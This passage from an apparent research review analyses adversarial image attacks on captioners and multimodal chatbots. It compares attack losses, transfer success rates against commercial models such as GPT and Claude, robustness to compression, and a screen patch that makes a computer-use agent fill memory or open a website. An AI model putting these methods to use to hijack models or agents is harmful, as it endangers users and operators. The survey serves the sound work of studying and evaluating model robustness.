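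Since $\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(z/2)+1)$, this is Carlini and Wagner's substitution with the limits of the budget in place of those of the pixel range. Wang, Wang and colleagues present it as their own and cite neither Carlini and Wagner's attack nor the early attacks on captioners. They may well have arrived at it independently, since it is a standard way to keep a variable within bounds.

They made the change because PGD had failed to force exact outputs on LLaVA, and they attributed this to the clipping, which makes the gradient jump. The failure probably came from the settings, since other teams have not had this problem on LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues forced every target with 10,000 steps and changes of up to four gray levels, Bailey and colleagues reached 99% at eight gray levels, and Malik and colleagues report rates close to 100% with the model's original encoder.

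VMA had an average success rate of 90.75% across four models in the published table, though the text gives 90.25%. The test combined five prompts, ten images and ten target sentences. GPT-4o judged whether the target had taken over the reply, a looser test than an exact match. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe their work as the first to show precise control over each output token with an imperceptible perturbation. Two groups, Schlarmann and Hein, and Bailey and colleagues, had already made multimodal language models output exact sentences in 2023, and Show-and-Fool had done the same with a captioner in 2017.

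A fairer comparison of VMA with PGD comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues, who ran both with a limit of 16 gray levels and required every character to match. They used five target sentences and 100 image-question pairs from each of two datasets, VLGuard and VQAv2. These are the success rates when the question is the same one the attack used:

| Model | PGD, VLGuard | VMA, VLGuard | PGD, VQAv2 | VMA, VQAv2 |
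|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 98.8% | 66.0% | 92.0% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8% | 85.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96.4% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 94.0% |

VMA did better on all four models with the first dataset but on only one with the second. Its success rate on InternVL-2.5 fell by more than half between two sets of ordinary questions, suggesting that its settings suit some inputs much better than others. Attention Hijacking, which takes gradient-sign steps with momentum and no change of variable, reached 88.0% to 98.8% across the same eight tests. A well-chosen step size seems to matter more than whether the attack clips the pixels or bounds them through a formula.

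### Keywords and free words

Show-and-Fool's keyword loss let a word appear anywhere in the caption. Newer attacks use keywords for scoring rather than in the loss. The clearest example is the 2026 attack by Schlarmann and Hein, which is designed to make a chatbot recommend a particular stock, car, phone or political party, but only when the user asks about that subject. The attack maximizes the sum of two log-probabilities, one for a normal reply to the first prompt and one for a complete target sentence later in the conversation, such as advice to buy GameStop stock.

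However, the attack counts as a success as long as the later reply contains "GameStop" and none of the listed rival companies or refusal phrases, and no earlier reply contains the word. An attacker who wants a keyword can choose a sentence that contains it, as Show-and-Fool's results had already suggested.

With a limit of eight gray levels, the attack worked on at least some images for every combination of three models and four targets. One of the models, Qwen3-VL, was generally harder to attack than the older Qwen2.5-VL. A version of the attack with only the target sentence in the loss failed almost completely after the first turn of the conversation. Schlarmann and Hein call this version a direct adaptation of their 2023 attack.

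This experiment also applies teacher forcing to a harder case than the captioning attacks did. During the optimization, the earlier replies in the conversation are fixed texts that the model wrote under normal conditions. In the test, the model writes new replies to the altered image, so the conversation before the target sentence differs from the one used in the optimization. The proof for greedy decoding doesn't cover this case. The attack still worked in conversations of up to 27 turns, though the optimization had used no more than eight.

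None of these papers sums over hidden words, as Xu, Wu and colleagues' partial-caption attack does. The nearest thing to a partial caption is in a second experiment by Bailey and colleagues, where LLaVA has to repeat the user's prompt inside a fixed email command. The variable part is always the user's own text, so every training prompt has a complete target and no sum is needed. This attack succeeded for 80% of prompts with a limit of four gray levels and 73% with a limit of eight. A larger limit can't make the best possible image worse, so the drop must come from the search for that image.

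Sponge examples, which are inputs that waste computing time, also use a partial target. Here they are images that keep the model writing for as long as possible. The attacker only has to prevent the token that ends the reply, and the rest of the output can be anything. With pixel changes of at most four gray levels, VMA made each of four models reach a 10,000-token limit in more than 70% of cases.

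An attack needs some text before the end token to compute that token's probability. Wang, Liu and colleagues use a fixed filler, two sentences about a detailed description repeated up to 128 tokens. They contrast this with repeatedly regenerating the model's reply and optimizing on the latest version. That alternative closely resembles Show-and-Fool's keyword mode, which refreshed its caption every five steps. The filler takes less computation and avoids uncertainty about the free words by choosing them in advance.

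### Answers that ignore the question

These results differ most from the early VQA results when the target answer doesn't suit the question. Xu and colleagues could rarely force an answer such as "silver" to a "How many" question, which they put down to the language prior.

The prior doesn't seem to have the same effect on multimodal language models. Of the five targets in the Attention Hijacking experiments, which included "Hello, Good morning.", only "None." could be a normal answer to a question about a picture. Yet the attack forced the exact target in 92.0% to 98.8% of cases on VQAv2 questions, averaged over all five targets. In one of VMA's examples, four models answered "Zoo" when asked how many plants a scene contained. A bigger perturbation budget is unlikely to explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues allowed a root-mean-square change of 20 gray levels and the limit here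 was 16.

The change in the models is a more likely reason. A chatbot has learned to greet people, apologize and ask for clarification, and these replies could follow almost any question. MCB had learned to choose short answers from a list, mostly ones that matched the question type. Some of the new targets are therefore less unlikely outputs for a chatbot than "silver" was for MCB. But VMA also made models answer a request to describe an image with the name of an academic conference, which is hard to explain this way.

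Longer targets remain harder. Wang, Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of VMA, and it is consistent with the gap in results between Schlarmann and Hein's two target sentences.

### One pattern of patches for every photograph

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) returned to attacking a dedicated captioner, BLIP, which has a transformer encoder and decoder but no large language model. The attack places the same noise in the same few patches of any photograph. Aafaq and colleagues had also reused one noise pattern, but only for photographs of a single class.

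The attack chooses the patches by running a batch of photographs through the encoder and taking the positions that most often receive the most attention. It then uses the Adam optimizer to change the pixels in those patches for 150 steps, lowering the captioner's ordinary loss for a target of the form "a picture of a balloon" plus a small attention term. Parekh built the patterns with 20 photographs from one dataset and tested them on 50 from another, MSCOCO.

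The main reported result is a success rate of 94% to 96% when the attack changes 7 of 577 patches. The 96% is the average given for a list of offensive words, but the individual rates for those words average 93.5%. The count of 577 includes the encoder's class token, which isn't part of the image. A 384 × 384 image has 576 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so the attack changes 1.2% of its area.

CaptionFool changes only a small part of the image, but the result would normally be seven squares of visible noise. Parekh calls the perturbation imperceptible but gives no limit on how much each pixel may change, and Patch-Fool, the image-classifier attack that CaptionFool is based on, deliberately has none. If the root-mean-square change inside the squares is 128 gray levels, the change over the whole image is about 14 levels, compared with half a level for Show-and-Fool. The attack could still fool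 an automatic system that no one is watching.

The targets are also narrower than the paper's phrase "arbitrary target captions" suggests, since they are 28 terms, all in the same short sentence. A caption seems to count as a success if it contains the term, because one of the captions shown for "bottle" is about a person on a motorcycle with a bottle. Parekh says none of the 11 inoffensive terms occurs in the MSCOCO training captions. This can't be right for "cake", a word Show-and-Tell had learned from the same dataset.

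The patterns for "eschew", a verb used in place of a noun, and "embonpoint", a rare word for plumpness, each worked on 94% of photographs. BLIP's decoder builds words from pieces and has learned from far more text than Show-and-Tell's, so the attacker has many more words to choose from.

Bailey and colleagues made LLaVA write their full target sentence for 95% of prompts with a 60 × 60 pixel patch covering 7% of the image. With a 40 × 40 patch, the rate was zero. CaptionFool needs less area, but forcing one word is easier than forcing a sentence.

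### Borrowed methods and similar ones

Few of these papers refer to the early captioning attacks. Schlarmann and Hein cite Show-and-Fool as related work but do not say they adapted it. Parekh cites both it and Xu, Wu and colleagues' attack as work on architectures that transformers have replaced. The papers acknowledge adapting only attacks on image classifiers and other recent attacks on multimodal models.

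The shared loss is weak evidence of influence, because several groups could easily have thought of it separately. Captioners and chatbots are both trained to raise the likelihood of the correct next word, and an attacker who wants to force a particular sentence can put it in place of the correct one.

| Early method | In the later white-box attacks | Link to the early work |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher-forced likelihood | Kept as the main loss | Schlarmann and Hein cite Show-and-Fool but state no adaptation |
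| Margin loss | Replaced by likelihood; appears in the theory of Attention Hijacking | Stated adaptation of Carlini and Wagner only in the attack on text readers |
| Tanh variable | Mostly replaced by clipping; returns as a sigmoid in VMA | Similarity without a citation |
| Search over $c$ | Replaced by a fixed L-infinity limit | PGD comes from work on classifiers |
| Penalty only beyond a budget | Replaced by the same fixed limit | None stated |
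| Keywords at free positions | Absent from the losses; used for scoring | Similarity only |
| Sum over hidden words | Absent; attackers choose the full text or a filler | None stated |

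## Experiments without access to the model's weights since 2023

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main multimodal models secret, so an outside attacker can't compute gradients through them. Many targeted attacks on these models rely on feature matching, as Chaturvedi and Garain's *Mimic and Fool* did, but that attack used the attacked model's own encoder. Against a commercial model, the attacker changes an image until its features match the target's on public encoders, then submits it to the commercial model and hopes the attack transfers. The early captioning experiments gave little reason to expect this to work, since attacks had mostly failed to transfer to captioners with different encoders.

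### Feature matching without the target's encoder

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) attacked open models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 as if the weights were secret. They compared two ways of altering a photograph to match a target sentence. Text matching pulls the photograph's features towards those of the sentence. Image matching uses a text-to-image generator to make an image from the sentence, then pulls the photograph's features towards those of the generated image. Pixel values could change by at most 8 gray levels.

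Text matching scored much higher than image matching on the public encoders, but lower on other models. On one CLIP model, photographs altered by text matching had an average similarity of 0.570 to the target sentence, compared with 0.302 for image matching. The text-matched photographs had probably overfitted to that encoder, since images generated from the target sentences scored only 0.313. The table shows how similar the models' replies were to the target sentence, averaged over several CLIP text encoders.

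| Model | Unaltered photograph | Text matching | Image matching | Image matching plus queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

Replies to unaltered photographs already score about 0.4, so image matching had almost no effect on LLaVA. This may be because the attack matched CLIP's summary vector, which LLaVA doesn't use.

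The attack in the last column also queries the model. The attacker sends it many slightly different copies of the image, checks which replies come closer to the target sentence, and uses this to estimate how to change the pixels. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but does need repeated access to the model. Zhao and colleagues describe the success rate as surprisingly high, although they report only similarity scores.

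Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tested commercial chatbots. They altered 100 photographs by up to 16 gray levels to push the photographs' features on several public encoders away from their original values. The images fooled Bard 22% of the time, GPT-4V 45%, Bing Chat 26% and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot 86%. Bing Chat also rejected 30% of the images because it detected noise in them.

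This attack was untargeted, and any description that got the main object wrong counted as a success. Dong and colleagues also tried to force a target sentence by raising its likelihood on several open multimodal models, a method that works well with full access to the model. On Bard this succeeded only 10% of the time, and success again meant only that the main object was wrong. They suggest that vision encoders resemble each other more than language models do, which would make the encoder the better part to attack without access to the weights.

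### Why attackers combine several encoders

A perturbation made on one encoder exploits some weaknesses that other encoders share and some that are peculiar to it. Only the shared ones help against a hidden model. Suppose that each encoder's gradient is the sum of a shared part $s$ and a part $r_i$ of its own, and that all these parts are at right angles to each other. Averaging over $m$ encoders keeps $s$ and shrinks the rest. The angle $\theta$ between the average and the hidden model's gradient then satisfies

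$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\sqrt{\|s\|^2 + \|r\|^2/m}\;\sqrt{\|s\|^2 + \|r\|^2}}$$

If the private parts are three times as long as the shared part, the cosine is 0.10 with one encoder and 0.16 with three. It cannot exceed 0.32, however many encoders the attacker adds, because the hidden model has a private part too.

In a test on Bard with 20 images, Dong and colleagues fooled it at most 5% of the time with a single encoder, 10% to 15% with two and 20% with all three. Each image accounts for five percentage points, so only the general trend means much.

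*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence from an attack called M-Attack. Leaving out one of its three encoders reduced success on GPT-4o from 95% to 66%. Leaving out a different one hardly affected success on GPT-4o but reduced it on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%. An attacker who doesn't know which public encoder a commercial model most resembles can cover more possibilities by using several.

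In 2018, Chen and colleagues improved transfer by requiring a larger confidence margin, though raising it further soon stopped helping. A larger margin moves the image further in the direction given by the known model's gradients, whereas attacking a group of encoders changes that direction. Chen and colleagues tested the margin mainly between captioners with the same type of CNN, so it is unclear how well a larger margin compensates for a different encoder.

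In feature matching, the closest equivalent of a larger margin is a closer match on the public encoders, which can even make the attack transfer less well. When Li and colleagues matched the whole altered image to the whole target picture, they got the closest match on the public encoders but the lowest success on the commercial models. M-Attack instead matches random crops of the altered image, so the target's features have to appear in many parts of it. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) also attributes weak transfer to overfitting, but traces the overfitting to using only the encoder's final layer.

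How to weight the encoders is less clear. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives less weight to encoders on which the match is improving quickly, so that the easy ones don't dominate. In a test on 100 images, this raised the success rate on GPT-4o only from 79% to 81%. A 2026 extension of the same attack does the opposite, giving those encoders more weight. The choice of weights probably matters much less than having several encoders.

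### Matching parts of the picture

FOA-Attack (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) matches the photograph to the target picture using both the summary vector for the whole image and groups of patch vectors. It pairs the groups in the two images using optimal transport, a method for finding the pairing with the smallest total mismatch.

For example, a target picture might contain a dog and some grass, and a photograph might have two regions, A and B. Region A has a similarity of 0.6 to the dog and 0.2 to the grass, and B has 0.5 and 0.4. If each region were altered to resemble its closest match, both would resemble the dog. Optimal transport uses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing A with the dog and B with the grass totals 1.0, while the reverse totals 0.7, so the grass is matched too.

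Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) extended this into an attack called IAU-FOA in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. It relaxes the pairing where a region has no good counterpart, and varies brightness and colour balance during optimization so that the pattern depends less on the peculiarities of one encoder.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, a step based on optimal transport brings the hidden model closer to the target than a step that pairs everything with everything. One condition is that improving a correct pair on the public encoder helps on the hidden model, while improving a wrong pair hurts. This nearly assumes transfer, so the proof can't explain why transfer happens. The proof covers the stricter pairing of the 2025 attack, not the relaxed one.

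### Success rates on commercial models

M-Attack and its successors measure success in roughly the same way. The commercial model describes both the altered photograph and the target picture, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues counted scores above 0.3 as successes. With 100 images and changes limited to 16 gray levels, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% on o1, 78% on Gemini 2.0, 37% on Claude 3.7 and 29% on Claude 3.5. On GPT-4o, the rate fell to 82% with a limit of 8 gray levels and to 26% with a limit of 4.

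At the limit of 16, the root-mean-square change was about 9 gray levels, roughly 17 times Show-and-Fool's average with full access to the captioner.

Later tests raised the threshold to 0.5, and the table shows their results. Each test used 1,000 pairs of photographs and target pictures and a limit of 16 gray levels. Jia, Gao and colleagues ran the 2025 tests, and Jia, Qin and colleagues ran the 2026 tests.

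| Model | Year of test | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 60.3% | 75.1% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 60.8% | 77.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 | 2025 | 44.8% | 53.4% | – |
| Claude 3.5 | 2025 | 6.0% | 11.9% | – |
| Claude 3.7 | 2025 | 8.9% | 15.8% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 21.9% | 29.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 28.5% | 35.0% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2026 | 31.2% | 34.2% | 78.9% |
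| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 30.9% | 34.0% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 42.5% | 47.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 53.5% | 58.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2026 | – | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2026 | – | – | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | – | – | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | – | – | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2026 | – | – | 81.2% |

The 2025 M-Attack figures are a successful replication. Li and colleagues ran their own test with 1,000 images and the same threshold, and got 61.4% on GPT-4o, 44.4% on Gemini 2.0 and 5.5% on Claude 3.5.

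FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack in 2025 calls for more caution because FOA-Attack tries again with a finer division of the picture when an attempt fails. If failure means failure on the commercial model, FOA-Attack got two chances and M-Attack only one. In a test with 100 images on GPT-4o, M-Attack had a success rate of 73%, while FOA-Attack reached 76% without the second attempt and 81% with it.

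The older attacks became much less effective on OpenAI's models and much more effective on Anthropic's. M-Attack's success rate fell from about 60% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to between 22% and 29% on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but it rose from under 10% on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 to 53.5% on Claude Opus 4.8. The 2026 tests differed from the earlier ones in using five encoders instead of three and asking for descriptions of at most 25 words. The extra encoders may explain part of the rise on Claude, but they can't easily explain the fall on GPT.

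*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also found recent Claude models easy to attack, with success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

The last five models in the table were new when Jia, Qin and colleagues tested them in August 2026. The best earlier attack on each GPT-5.6 model succeeded 25% to 32% of the time, so a model's apparent resistance to older attacks is a poor predictor of its resistance to newer ones.

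Reasoning models are no safer than ordinary ones. On 100 images, FOA-Attack succeeded 81% of the time on o3 and 16% on the thinking version of Claude 3.7, about the same rates as on ordinary models from the same companies. The likely reason, given by both Jia, Gao and colleagues and Li and colleagues, is that these models reason in text after a similar vision component has processed the image.

Tests with 100 images tend to give higher success rates than tests with 1,000. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 95% with 100 images and 86.8% with 1,000 at the same threshold. IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% over six commercial models with 100 pairs and 75.0% with 1,000. Jia, Qin and colleagues chose IAU-FOA's settings using sets of 100 pairs, which may have inflated the smaller test's results.

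Simple image processing gives some protection. In the test with 100 pairs, JPEG compression reduced IAU-FOA's average only from 85.5% to 80.3%, but the best of six defences reduced it to 58.7%.

### From the exact caption to a similar one

Most early captioning attacks counted as successful only if the model wrote the target caption word for word. The newer standard is looser. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the target was "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911", and after the attack BLIP-2 wrote "a pencil drawing of sports car is shown".

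This output fails the exact test at the second word. The two sentences share only "a" and "of", so BLEU-1 is 0.25, and they have no two-word sequence in common, so BLEU-4 is zero. But in M-Attack's evaluation, the judge is told to ignore differences in phrasing and minor details, and to reserve scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for texts with the same subject but missing details or a different perspective. A judge that followed these instructions would give this pair at least 0.5, so the output would count as a success in all the tests in the table.

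The looser test is suitable if the attacker wants someone to believe that the picture shows a sports car, but not if the attacker needs the word "Porsche", a web address or an instruction to the reader.

Depending on the test, M-Attack succeeds against GPT-4o almost always or only rarely. Li and colleagues also labelled each target picture in the smaller set with keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked whether the description contained them or similar words.

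| Test | Images | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score above 0.3 | 100 | 95% |
| At least one keyword | 100 | 82% |
| At least half the keywords | 100 | 54% |
| All the keywords | 100 | 13% |
| Judge's threshold 0.3 | 1,000 | 86.8% |
| Judge's threshold 0.5 | 1,000 | 61.4% |
| Judge's threshold 0.7 | 1,000 | 39.9% |
| Judge's threshold 0.9 | 1,000 | 5.6% |

At least 13 of the 95 successes in the smaller set contained none of the target's keywords. In the larger set, about a quarter of the images passed at a threshold of 0.3 but failed at 0.4. The judge's instructions describe scores in this range as related texts with the same general theme but different descriptions, so counting them as targeted successes is generous. The success rate of over 90% in the paper's title holds only for the smaller set at the lowest threshold.

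A threshold of 0.5 is more reasonable, and descriptions of unrelated pictures rarely reach it. In the 2026 tests, the weakest attack succeeded on only about 0.1% of pairs. The judge can still be too lenient. Its instructions allow extra information that doesn't contradict the other text, so a description that mentions both the original object and the target could pass.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a 0% success rate at a threshold of 0.9 for four older attacks on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Older attacks such as AnyAttack were already weak at lower thresholds, so these results provide little evidence about newer attacks.

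These tests also differ from the Show-and-Fool experiments in that the attacker chooses a target picture rather than a target sentence. Li and colleagues first define success as producing an exact target description, but they call this intractable and match a picture instead. It is intractable only without the weights, since white-box attacks routinely make open models produce exact sentences. None of the tests on commercial models reports how often the output exactly matched a chosen sentence.

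The replies can also be hard to classify. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from the browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog, a clear success for the attack. For a photograph of a bird altered to resemble scissors, the descriptions shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features, which some judges might count as a success and others might not.

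### Two black-box attacks without a chosen output

Two attacks from 2024 follow the earlier captioning and VQA work more directly, but neither forces a chosen output.

*AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) attacked the captioners Show-Attend-and-Tell and BLIP by querying them. The attack uses attention weights from a captioning network to choose which pixels to change. It tries many candidate changes, combines the better ones, and keeps those that make the caption less similar to the human descriptions. On MSCOCO, BLEU-4 fell from 0.250 to 0.119 for Show-Attend-and-Tell and from 0.266 to 0.200 for BLIP. If the attention weights came from the attacked copy of Show-Attend-and-Tell, that test wasn't fully black-box.

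Li, Ni and colleagues report larger score drops with their attack than with Show-and-Fool or GEM, but they probably didn't use GEM at full strength. In their test, GEM lowered BLEU-4 on Show-Attend-and-Tell by only 0.083. An attack that forces an unrelated caption should bring the score close to zero, and GEM had succeeded for over 99% of captions in its original experiment.

*VQAttack* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a public pretrained model to alter images, then transfers them to separately fine-tuned VQA models. It uses ChatGPT to combine the question and the correct answer into a sentence, hides the answer, and changes the image's pixels so that the public model can't fill it in. It also replaces words in the question with synonyms, whereas the 2017 attack by Xu and colleagues did not change the question. Any answer outside the list of correct ones counts as a success, so the attacker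 can't choose which wrong answer the model gives.

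## What the experiments assume about the attacker

In 2017, Xu and colleagues limited their conclusions to an attacker who has the whole model and works in a "non-physical" setting, where the altered image reaches the model exactly as the attacker made it. Other assumptions in the early experiments were less explicit. The attacker knew the question in advance, and the model usually gave the same output for the same image. Most targets were outputs the model already tended to give, and the attacker gained only a wrong caption or answer.

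### Having the weights

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (2020), Evtimov, Howes and colleagues argued that real attackers usually know part of a system, because companies often build on public components and datasets. They compared five kinds of attacker on six models that use a meme's picture and text to label it hateful or harmless. There are only two labels, so an attack only has to flip the answer, which is much easier than forcing a model to produce a chosen caption.

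| What the attacker has | How the attack on the picture works | Correct labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Gradients through the model | 98% |
| The training data | Attack on a similar model trained on the same data | 44% |
| The image feature extractor | Feature matching | 45% |
| Public image classifiers | Attack on several classifiers at once | 12–17% |
| No expertise | Random noise | 5–8% |

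The 98% is for models whose developers trained the image network together with the rest of the model. The other models used a public object detector without retraining it. With full access to these models, the attack flipped only 24% of the labels, while an attack with access to only the detector flipped 45%. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so the 24% reflects a poor attack. Gradients could not pass through the step where the detector discards overlapping regions, and Evtimov and colleagues treat the 24% as a lower bound.

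The feature-matching attack altered a meme's picture so that its features nearly matched those of another picture, which would reverse the label if paired with the same text. The attack resembles *Mimic and Fool*, and it worked because the detector was public and unchanged. However, the meme models labelled only 59% to 63% of the memes correctly before any attack, and many of those correct answers probably had small margins that made them easy to flip.

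Today an attacker can often download the entire model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* uses this fact to justify attacks on the encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models it tests. An image made with a public encoder could work against any product that uses the same one. The experiment paired 1,000 photographs with random target pictures and counted a success if a language model judged that the new description matched the target. With changes of up to 26 gray levels, the targeted success rate was 47% on Granite-Vision, 28% on FastVLM, 21% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on all four.

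The search ran for only 50 steps, which may explain some of the low rates. Phi's rate stayed at about 2% when the budget rose from 13 to 51 gray levels. If the small budget were the only obstacle, the rate should have risen, so the search may have got stuck.

Full access is therefore a realistic assumption for products built on open models, though not for commercial models with secret weights.

### Knowing the question

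Xu and colleagues needed to run their VQA attack separately for each question, and they scored each image only on the question it was made for. An attacker who posts a picture online can't know what people will ask a chatbot about it.

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, tried to make one altered photograph produce the same target text $T$ whatever the prompt. The straightforward method adds up the loss over a list of prompts $t_1, \dots, t_k$:

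$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta,\, t_i),\, T\big)$$

Their own method, CroPA, also changes the prompts during the optimization:

$$\min_{\delta_v}\,\max_{\delta_t}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta_v,\, t+\delta_t),\, T\big)$$

The change $\delta_t$ applies to the vectors that represent the prompt's words inside the model. The attack updates the image to make the target more likely, and every few steps it updates the prompt vectors to make the target less likely. This optimizes the image against prompts that are harder than the ones on the list. The test uses ordinary text prompts without $\delta_t$.

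The table shows how often OpenFlamingo answered exactly "unknown" when pixels were changed by up to 16 gray levels. The last two methods used ten prompts.

| Type of prompt | One prompt | Ten prompts | CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 24% | 67% | 92% |
| Questions about the particular image | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| Classification | 21% | 64% | 70% |
| Captioning | 5% | 31% | 34% |
| Average | 22% | 62% | 74% |

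Using more than ten prompts added little. CroPA passed an average success rate of 60% after about 500 steps, while the simpler method needed more than 1,000. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps for a single question. The same number of steps can now cover a wide range of prompts, though each step takes more computation on a modern model.

An attack that makes the model answer "unknown" to every question suits someone who wants to hide what a picture shows, which is one of the uses Luo and colleagues have in mind. It suits someone who wants to mislead a user less well, because a user who asks several questions will notice the repeated answer. Chaturvedi and Garain's feature matching avoids this problem, but only when the answers the attacker wants fit another picture.

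CroPA still requires access to the model's weights. When its perturbations were transferred to models with a very different architecture, the success rate was near zero, and between the related models BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP it was about 10%. The rate was also near zero when Luo and colleagues applied a perturbation to other photographs.

The later *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) tested images meant to make a model output a chosen phrase under any prompt, collecting 6,615 replies from four open models. The replies differed from the normal ones in 66.4% of cases, but only 50 (0.76%) contained any trace of the target and two (0.03%) contained it word for word. The method probably caused much of the failure. It first optimizes an artificial-looking image with full access to the models, then uses a separate public network to convert that image into faint noise that is added to an ordinary photograph.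 The second stage does not check that the noise still produces the phrase. Even so, the gap between 66.4% and 0.03% is a good reason to distrust any success rate that counts every changed reply.

### Delivering exact pixel values

Websites commonly resize and compress the pictures people upload, and a chatbot may resize them again. Suppose an attack adds 8 gray levels to one pixel and subtracts 8 from the next, in a checkerboard pattern. If software halves the picture's size by averaging neighbouring pixels, the pattern vanishes. A broad patch of pixels all made 8 levels brighter would survive.

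*Seeing No Evil* (2026) shows how severe the loss can be. Its attack is a jailbreak, meaning that it makes a model comply with requests it has learned to refuse. These are its success rates on Qwen-VL after common changes to the altered images:

| Change to the altered image | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Slight random noise | 91% |
| Colour jitter of +10% | 85% |
| Colour jitter of −10% | 16% |
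| Resizing to 90% | 10% |
| Slight blur | 9% |
| JPEG compression at quality 90 | 6% |

Quality 90 is mild compression that most people would not notice. The attack survived random noise much better than blur or compression, which suggests that it depended on fine detail.

Transfer attacks seem to hold up better, as IAU-FOA did under JPEG compression, perhaps because the features that different encoders share are coarser. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. Their transfer attack on GPT-4V worked best when they optimized the image at a low resolution (180 pixels), and showing the model that image at other resolutions made little difference.

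An attacker can also prepare for such changes by averaging the loss over random transformations $\tau$, such as blurring or compressing the image by different amounts:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(\tau(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The evidence for this method on multimodal models is mixed. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the method substantially improves robustness for all the attacks tested, but M-Attack's average success under JPEG compression is 38% both with and without the method.

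The problem is easier if the attacker knows the exact processing. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that operate a Windows computer. The agent takes a screenshot, a screen parser marks the buttons and text, and a Llama 3.2 model reads the result and writes code to move the mouse or type. The attacker controls one patch, about a seventh of the screen, which may be part of the wallpaper or a picture in a social media post. The researchers rounded the patch to whole gray levels after every step and included an approximation of the agent's resizing in the optimization. The attack succeeded every time on the prompt and screenshot used to make the patch.

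Larger, less restricted changes can survive even heavy compression. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests an attack on robot-control models using changes that aren't limited to faint noise. At JPEG quality 10, the attack still scored 90% on one model and 100% on another. Unaltered scenes scored 23% and 14% on the same measure.

Physical attacks on multimodal models also exist. *Breaking the weakest link* describes earlier work on autonomous driving in which an attack changed the vehicle's path in 70% of physical trials. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) uses triangles of light to make models perform worse in real scenes. Both attacks are very different from printing a photograph with faint noise and making a model write a chosen sentence about it. A camera would blur, resample and recolour the print together, and in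 *Seeing No Evil* either blurring or resizing alone nearly stopped the attack.

### Getting the same output twice

Apart from DenseCap, the early models normally gave the same output for the same image, so an attacker who succeeded once could expect to succeed again. Chatbots and agents often sample their output instead. A setting called temperature controls the sampling. At 0 the model always takes the likeliest token, and at 1 it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

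Aichberger and colleagues continued the optimization until every token of the target had a probability above 99%, so that the attack would also work when the model samples its output. At temperature 1, this guarantees a success rate of at least 72% for their 33-token target program and 59% for their 52-token one. The measured rates were higher. The rates in the table are for prompts and screens that the researchers had not used to make the patch, and only an exact copy of the target program counted as a success.

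| Patch and target program | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0, different screen parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper, fill the computer's memory | 100% | 89% | 59% |
| Wallpaper, open a website | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| Social media post, fill the computer's memory | 100% | 75% | 62% |
| Social media post, open a website | 100% | 84% | 98% |

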